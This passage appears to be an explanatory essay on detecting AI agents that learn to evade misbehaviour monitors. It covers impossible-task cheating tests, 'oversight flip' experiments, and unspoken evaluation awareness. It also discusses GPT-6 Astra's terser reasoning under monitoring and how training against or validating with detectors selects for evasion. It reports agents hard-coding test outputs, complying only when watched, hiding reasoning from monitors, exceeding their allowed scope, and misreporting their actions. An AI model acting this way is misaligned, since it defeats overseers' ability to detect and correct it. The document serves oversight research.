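The number of passes measures how much the agent cheats, and the share of those passes that the monitor flags measures its recall on the agent's current behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues tested monitors this way on their tasks, two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but 42% to 65% on the repair tasks. In some of the missed cases, the agent had justified following a wrong test as "backward compatibility", and the monitor classified this as legitimate.

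The company has to keep the prompt the same in both runs, because the improvement from a prompt change could easily be mistaken for an effect of training. On conflicting contest problems, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Giving the agent a way to hand the task to a person also lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting repairs from 54% to 9%.

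An agent can also pass an impossible task without cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, almost no attempts passed, and in most of those that did, the agent seemed to have made its solution more general to allow for unexpected tests. The larger worry is that the agent will learn to recognise impossible tasks and behave well only on those. The company should keep these tasks out of training, vary how it makes them, and compare the results with audits of ordinary work.

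### Runs with and without a monitor

An agent might also behave well only when it expects someone to notice. To test for this, the company can give it the same tasks twice and vary only its reasons to think that it is monitored. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, call the difference the *oversight flip*:

**oversight flip = compliance rate when monitored − compliance rate when unmonitored**

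They wanted to know whether training could widen this gap without rewarding it. They first trained Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, to value helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. None of the training examples showed it behaving differently when unobserved. They then used reinforcement learning in three settings where following a company rule made the model less helpful. As a sales agent, for example, it had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. A file in its workspace indicated whether the session was monitored, and all the training sessions were monitored.

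In this training, a model that always complied earned the same reward as one that complied only when monitored. The gap in compliance between monitored and unmonitored cases rose from 10 to 95 percentage points in the sales setting, from 1 to 61 in a coding setting, and from 18 to 43 in a setting where the model had to withhold answers on sensitive topics. A control model that received the same reinforcement learning but lacked the implanted traits showed no dependence on monitoring in two of the three settings. It showed some in the third, apparently because it was following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight.

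The coding company creates the same ambiguity if its detector scores every training episode. A check of monitored episodes would show only that compliance had improved. But Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits they expected to produce a flip, and the three settings are variations on one conflict. The result reproduced fully on one other model, partly on a second, and not on the Nemotron models. In some runs the gap had begun to shrink within the 20 training steps. The study is good evidence that training can widen the gap, but the company can't use it to estimate how likely this is for its own agent.

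The test also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose it behaves as if monitored in a share p₁ of the monitored runs and p₀ of the unmonitored ones. Then

**observed gap = (p₁ − p₀) × true gap**

Telling a model that nobody is testing it often doesn't convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still indicated that they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time. If the company's agent expects a monitor in every monitored run and in 55% of the others, a true gap of 20 percentage points will show up as only 9. If it expects a monitor in every run, the test will show no gap, even if the agent would act differently when it expected no monitor.

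A gap can also arise without any strategy on the agent's part, for example because the monitoring notice makes the prompt longer and distracts the agent. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the evaluation alone can't distinguish this kind of fragility from a strategic response to being evaluated. The company can at least compare the effect of the monitoring notice with that of an irrelevant notice of the same length.

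### Recognising a test without saying so

The obvious way to check whether an agent believes it is being tested is to look for mentions of testing in its reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls such mentions *unprompted* evaluation awareness and distinguishes them from *prompted* awareness, a model's ability to tell evaluations from real use when asked.

An agent and its visible signs can change in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. A fall in mentions may therefore mean only that a model has stopped voicing its suspicions.

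Activations might reveal those unspoken suspicions, but current methods don't do so reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted it reliably. They had built all these tools on the original model, so tools built on the trained one might do better. But a company would rarely have labels like the section sign for its own agent.

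Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it are different things. What the model thinks the test is for may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting the different ways models describe an evaluation, because they affect behaviour differently and a single rate would hide this.

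### Changing the awareness itself

If training makes an agent better at recognising tests, its test results can improve with no change in how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose the coding agent cheats on 10% of impossible tasks when it recognises them as tests and on 50% when it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of the tasks as tests, it cheats on 46% overall. If training raises recognition to 60%, the overall rate falls to 26%, even though the agent still cheats on 10% of the tasks it recognises and 50% of those it doesn't.

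To separate the two effects, researchers can remove sentences about being tested from the agent's reasoning, let it continue from the edited text, and compare the results before and after training. In the example, the agent would still cheat on 50% of the tasks after training. If that figure had fallen to 5%, training would have changed more than the agent's ability to recognise tests.

In their anti-scheming study of September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models took fewer covert actions, but they also showed more awareness of being evaluated. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added or removed reasoning about being evaluated. The low rate in tests may therefore depend at least partly on the models recognising that they are being tested. Editing the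 reasoning can't settle how large this effect is in real use, because it changes only the awareness that a model puts into words, and a model may react differently to edited reasoning than to its own.

There seems to be no direct replication from 2026, and related results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested changed the answers of openly available reasoning models only slightly, if at all. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found almost no evaluation awareness in their model before or after reinforcement learning, so a model can respond strongly to monitoring without suspecting a test.

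*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up to the anti-scheming work, argues for studying a wider category called *metagaming*, which includes any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The boundaries are blurry in practice. In one transcript that OpenAI published, the model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear which it thought it was in. Metagaming also isn't misbehaviour in itself. A reply quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a post that disputes the findings, points out that observed reward hacking stayed very low in the training run studied.

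Evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a serious limitation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### What the evidence on GPT-6 Astra settles

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because flags for serious misbehaviour roughly halved while its reasoning became harder to monitor. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls fewer attempts at misbehaviour and greater skill at hiding them "exactly the scary combination".

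To compare flag counts, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of its coding agent, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn, with a language model simulating the tool responses. Both models faced the same tasks with the same coverage, so neither an easier workload nor missing logs can explain the fall in flags. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for the fall from 73 flags to 34 runs from about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

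The remaining explanations are less harm, fewer false alarms and lower recall. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and false alarms played no part, the monitor's recall for Astra would be about 47% of its recall for Sol. OpenAI's tests make some loss of recall plausible. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, a forbidden target planted as bait. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed some of the attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

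A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack, so it matters what the monitor in the 54,218-task comparison read. OpenAI writes that it judged misalignment there from the chain of thought, but it also describes its production monitor as reading actions and tool outputs. Many of the flagged behaviours, such as using a service's secret key without permission, would be visible in the actions. A loss of more than half the monitor's recall therefore seems unlikely if it saw the actions, but more plausible if it relied mainly on the reasoning.

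Several tests judged Astra by what it did, so terse reasoning could not have hidden its failures:

| Test, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a honeypot during nearly impossible hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |

OpenAI built the tests in the last two rows after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have trained on them. These results are the best evidence that Astra's behaviour has changed and not only its reasoning, but they don't cover every setting. When AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks with internet access apparently left on by accident, it acted outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The system card gives no figure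 for Sol on this test.

Awareness of being tested could also have lowered Astra's flag count. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If those 9.6% were typical tasks and awareness prevented all serious misbehaviour in them, flags would fall by only about a tenth, which is too little to explain the result by itself. Awareness might be concentrated in the most tempting tasks, but when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed signs of it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Astra might also have been aware of being tested without showing it in its reasoning. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to identify the original session chose Astra's simulated one instead 42.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. But Astra might be better than the judge model at telling them apart.

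The problem is greater in Apollo Research's tests, where Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In the label-falsification test described earlier, Sol's falsification rate was 36% and Astra's was 0.17%. Apollo doesn't consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

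The evidence makes it likely that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in the kinds of coding and office work that OpenAI tested. It doesn't establish that serious misbehaviour has halved, because the comparison doesn't report the monitor's recall for each model. OpenAI could test this without new simulations by running a monitor that sees only actions over both sets of 54,218 trajectories. If that monitor also raised half as many flags for Astra, it would no longer be a good explanation that the original monitor misses more because Astra's reasoning reveals less. A random audit of the unflagged trajectories would cover misbehaviour that both monitors miss.

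### Reading the results together

The coding company can run all these tests on its own agent. To tell evasion from drift, it also needs to keep a copy of the agent from before the penalty and run it on this week's tasks. If the detector's recall has fallen for the old agent too, the tasks or tools have changed. If recall is still 90% for the old agent but 9% for the new one, training is the likely cause.

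Flags have fallen in every row of the table. "Audit" is the rate of harm in randomly chosen unflagged episodes, and "gap" is the difference in harm between unmonitored and monitored runs.

| Held-out detector | Audit | Score distribution | Gap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | Same or lower | Fewer high scores, no pile-up below the threshold | Near zero, with good reason to think that the agent believed the difference | Real reduction |
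| Same number of flags | Higher | Pile-up below the threshold, or no visible trace | Any | Evasion, if recall is still high for the old agent |
| Fewer flags | Higher | Pile-up below the threshold, or no visible trace | Any | Evasion, with blind spots that both detectors share |
| Same or fewer flags | Higher, mainly on new kinds of work | Often shifts for harmless episodes too | Unchanged | Drift, if recall has also fallen for the old agent |
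| Fewer flags if it uses the same logs | Same for scored episodes, possibly higher for unscored ones | Fewer scores in total, similar shape | Unchanged | Lost coverage |
| Same number of flags | Same | Fewer high scores among harmless episodes | Unchanged | Fewer false alarms, with no change in harm |
| Fewer flags | Same or lower in monitored work | Fewer high scores | Wide | Undecided: less harm where the agent expects a monitor, unknown elsewhere |
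| Fewer flags | No harm found, but too few audits to rule out evasion | Fewer high scores | Near zero, but the agent may expect a monitor in both conditions | Undecided |

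## Deciding what to do when evasion is found

Suppose the tests point to evasion. The detector still catches 90% of tampering by the old agent but only 9% by the new one, so 182 of the new agent's 200 broken patches ship every week. The company could respond in several ways, some of which add to the pressure that caused the problem.

### Limiting the damage

The company should first stop treating the flag rate as evidence of safety. This requires only another way to measure harm, such as random audits. This step takes reviewers' time but puts no pressure on the agent. The detector can stay connected, since it still blocks 18 broken patches a week.

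The company can then return to the version of the agent that it saved before adding the penalty. The old agent tampers just as often, but the detector blocks 180 of its attempts, so 20 broken patches ship instead of 182. The company loses everything useful that the agent has learned since. Going back adds no pressure to evade the detector, but repeating the same training will probably produce the same result.

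The company may not have to restart from before the penalty training. Suppose it saved 16 checkpoints during that training and knows that the last one evades the detector. If the detector's recall never rose between checkpoints, the company can find where the drop began by testing four of them, starting with the eighth, then the fourth or the twelfth, and so on. It should restart from somewhat before the drop, because training can reinforce an evasive habit before the habit is common enough to measure. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, the activations shifted although cheating never became common.

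Other systems may also have learned from the evasive agent, for instance if it wrote their training examples or graded their work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, says developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that they can undo its effects, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

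### Repairing the task or the grader

Neither step changes the reward for tampering. To change it, the company has to repair the tasks or the grader, which it can do only if it can find the flaws. The repair takes engineers' time, and the agent's pass rate will look worse once cheats no longer count.

Suppose the company adds hidden tests, and a patch that fails them earns 0. As with shutdown, hard-coding is no longer worthwhile for the agent once the tests catch more than 78% of it. The hidden tests are also a detector that the agent trains against, and they may have blind spots. But the easiest way to pass a varied set of fresh tests is usually to write working code, so most of the pressure is towards doing that. The company should also look for flaws that the agent doesn't mention in its reasoning, since repairing only the ones it does mention puts pressure on the agent to leave them out.

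The company may not know whether the grader or the penalty is more to blame. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines call for *ablations* after a serious incident, which means rerunning the training with one element removed. The company could train small copies of its agent with the repaired grader, half with the penalty and half without. If neither group hard-codes outputs, the company can drop the penalty.

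### Continuing to train against the detector

The company could instead retrain the detector on the new kinds of tampering and continue. It would need labelled examples from the current agent. Random audits of unflagged episodes would find about one example per 54 audits, so collecting 100 would take about 5,400 audits, or 1,800 hours at 20 minutes each. The company could get labelled examples with far less work by giving the agent impossible tasks.

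It is harder to justify assuming that the agent will learn to work honestly before it finds the detector's next blind spot. Each round renews the pressure to evade, and flags will fall whether the agent becomes honest or finds a new blind spot, so the company needs a fresh independent measurement every time. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research notes that training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is, and a detector whose recall has just dropped from 90% to 9% has shown little robustness.

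Strengthening the penalty makes sense only if the detector still catches a reasonable share of the harm. At a recall of 9%, the earlier break-even formula gives a penalty of about 69. An honest episode would then earn 2 − 71f on average, where f is the false alarm rate, so the agent would do better to avoid any kind of task with f above 2.8%. The agent would also gain far more from each further reduction in recall.

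A stronger KL term slows useful learning, and it helps only if the reference model behaves well. Suppose the company uses the evasive agent as the new reference, and this agent evades 99 times for every honest answer. The company then repairs the grader so that honesty earns 1 more than evasion. The trained model still evades in 97% of cases with β = 1, but in fewer than 1% with β = 0.1. A strong KL term would preserve the evasion, so it makes sense only after a rollback.

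### Withholding the agent

If none of these repairs works in time, the company can withhold the agent. This costs revenue and assumes that customers can wait or use the old version. Withholding the agent puts no training pressure on its weights, but the company may later be tempted to release whichever successor passes the same tests.

OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and carried on with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which amounts to rolling back all the training that produced the problem.

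Delay hurts a developer more when it has close rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week of delay lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers. It adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. But Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

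### Using a detector only to accept or reject

The company could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to accept or discard each finished agent. The 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this differs in kind from penalising flags during training.

In the post's example, a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developer intends, only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer penalises failure during training instead, the chance probably stays near 10%. This estimate assumes that a small change would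 turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned one that passes, so training will tend to make that change. According to the post, this estimate is a judgement about how training behaves, while the 50% figure follows from the set-up.

Suppose half of the coding company's training runs are good, meaning the agent seldom ships broken code, and the detector passes every good run and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 runs, 50 good ones and 5 bad ones pass. The company discards the other 45, and 91% of the runs it accepts are good.

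Now suppose the company trains every run against the detector until the run passes. Because it discards nothing, training does better than 91% only if more than 82% of the bad runs (about 41 of 50) become good instead of learning to evade. If the company trains only the 45 runs that failed, the 5 bad runs that had already passed stay bad, so more than 91% of the 45 have to become good.

Nobody knows this share for a real agent. Most of Wong and colleagues' runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating, which suggests a share far below 82%. However, Jiang and colleagues' activation-based penalty nearly eliminated cheating.

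A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that keeping detectors out of training is not always best. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

**odds that an accepted run is good = (pass rate of good runs / pass rate of bad runs) × odds that any run is good**

Training against the detector usually lowers the first factor, because more bad runs pass, but it may raise the second. It pays if the second rises by more than the first falls. In the company's case, the odds for checking alone are 10 × 1, or 10 to 1. The table compares this with training against the detector:

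| | Good before the check | Bad runs that pass | Good after the check | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 50% | 10% | 91% | 45% |
| Train until it passes, 60% of bad runs reform | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Train until it passes, 90% of bad runs reform | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| The same with 60% reforming, then check with another detector | 80% | 33% | 92% | 13% |

In the last row, the second detector catches two thirds of the agents that evade the first. This does slightly better than checking alone and wastes far fewer runs, but it depends on the two detectors having different blind spots. If 90% of the evasive runs also got past the second detector, only 82% of accepted runs would be good.

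The reply gives two further arguments for training. First, a developer that can afford only one run will probably deploy the model whether or not it passes, so a check used only at the end achieves little, while a penalty during training might at least produce a good model. Second, a detector may work better early in training, when the model is too weak to fake the result and its values have not yet settled. This second argument is a conjecture, and the experiments with penalties give a reason to doubt it, because small models learned to evade detectors by trial and error, apparently without needing to understand them.

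The detector can also end up passing bad runs more often than good ones, as the word-based detector did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The check then does harm, and the company would do better to take the first run it trains.

### How repeated checks become selection

The 91% holds for any number of attempts if each is an independent run from the same recipe. But developers usually look at what failed, change the recipe and try again. *Validating against a misalignment detector* acknowledges this and says that overfitting to a validation set is possible, though much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

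Suppose the company tries two changes to its recipe and keeps the one that passes the detector more often. The first adds solvable tasks, which makes more runs good. The second trains the agent to write tidier code, which also happens to make hard-coded outputs look like ordinary logic:

| Recipe | Good runs | Bad runs that pass | Pass rate | Accepted runs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
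| More solvable tasks | 60% | 10% | 64% | 94% |
| Tidier code | 50% | 40% | 70% | 71% |

The company would choose tidier code. The detector has not penalized any agent, but the engineers' changes have begun to fit the training recipe to the detector's blind spots, as training against the detector would do more quickly.

Checking the same agent again has a similar effect. If a bad agent has a 10% chance of passing each check, independently, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. If a company accepts any agent that passes at least one of five checks, only 71% of the agents it accepts will be good. To keep that share above 80%, it could allow at most two checks. The share doesn't fall this way with fresh runs, because the company replaces each failure with a run that has an even chance of being good.

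Runs are also less independent than the calculation assumes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that successive runs usually share most of their design, so each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the whole approach. Suppose the company thinks its recipe is equally likely to produce good runs 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The average chance of a good run is still 50%, and if the first run passes, it has a 91% chance of being good. If the first run fails and the second passes, the second has only a 69% chance of being good. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third has a 55% chance. The chance falls because the failures make it likely that the recipe is bad, even though the detector has not changed. The same reasoning applies to any successor that OpenAI trains from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model.

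The reply recommends making use of this by testing recipes on throwaway runs and abandoning those that fail. That is better than choosing recipes at random, but using a detector's results to choose the next recipe also adapts that recipe to the detector. The company should therefore check the final agent with a detector whose results did not influence any of the recipes.

### How reserve detectors are used up

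A detector stays in reserve only until the company acts on its results. Suppose the company has one detector for blocking, a second for comparing recipes and a third that it reads only before a release. If the third finds evasion and the company changes the recipe in response, that detector has helped choose the recipe, so the next release needs a new final check.

A detector held in reserve can become less useful before anyone reads its output, as the unused judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments did. The company can estimate this effect by training a throwaway copy of the agent against one detector and measuring how much worse the other detectors become at finding the remaining harm.

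The company can easily replace some reserves by writing new impossible tasks or drawing a new random sample of episodes for each check. Detectors that use a new kind of evidence are much scarcer, because there are only a few kinds: actions, activations, written reasoning and the results of the work. It makes sense to use the replaceable reserves for routine comparisons and save these detectors. The company can also keep a reserve useful for longer by having whoever runs the check report only a pass or a fail, since a list of failed episodes lets engineers fix those episodes without fixing similar ones.

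Outsiders can hold a reserve more reliably than the team that trains the agent. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will receive training checkpoints and records of interventions during training. Among other claims, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Mowshowitz thinks this falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

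### Setting stopping rules in advance

Once a training run is expensive and half finished, people can usually find an interpretation of the evidence that favours continuing. Before training starts, the company should therefore write down what it will measure, which result will stop the run and how many attempts it will make.

The number of cheats the detector misses is a better basis for a stopping rule than flags or recall, because flags fall when the agent evades the detector and recall is hard to measure when cheating is rare. Before the penalty, the agent cheated to pass 200 of 400 impossible tasks, and the detector missed 20 of those cheats. The company could stop the run if the detector misses more than 35 at any checkpoint. If nothing has changed, chance would trigger this rule less than once in 1,000 checks. If the true average number of misses has risen to 50, a single check would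 trigger it more than 98% of the time. If harm has fallen, the count would drop to about 2 and the run would continue.

The rule should also limit the number of attempts, because allowing more attempts requires a stricter check on each one. Earlier, 162 clean audits by a perfect auditor left a 5% chance of missing an agent that still does all its harm. If the company allows four attempts, each with a fresh sample, the chance that at least one such agent gets through could reach almost 20%. To keep the total at 5%, the company has to limit the chance to 1.25% per attempt, which takes 236 clean audits each time. With ten attempts, each would take 286. The company can allow many attempts if it fixes their number beforehand and the auditors can recognise the harm, but more audits won't help with a blind spot that all the attempts share.

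Finally, the rule has to cover what happens if nobody decides. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports, the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) gives that time as 30 minutes for OpenAI's August safeguards.

### What developers have committed to

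Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. Someone who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.

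The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but developers should tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI would thus keep its monitors of reasoning out of the reward while still training against detectors of what a model does. This is narrower than a rule that all detectors be used only for validation. The guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block progress. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

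This protects the reasoning from direct penalties, but the selection described above can still affect it, because OpenAI uses misalignment flags in deciding whether to continue or change a run. The company does at least look for the resulting damage. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

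OpenAI has accidentally broken the rule against grading reasoning, and Redwood Research mentions that Anthropic has too, naming Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both companies count this as an accident, which suggests that they share the norm, but an outsider can't verify that a given model's training followed it.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases will stop a run that should stop. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would then rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue, and might approve a dangerous model. He also objects that a rule which only blocks dangerous deployments may act too late, because a developer that waits until the danger is close may not be able to stop as quickly as it expected.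 The lack of a convincing case is less of a problem for the coding company than for a frontier developer, because the company can count broken patches and agree on a limit beforehand, but for harms that nobody can count, a veto still depends on someone being willing to use it.
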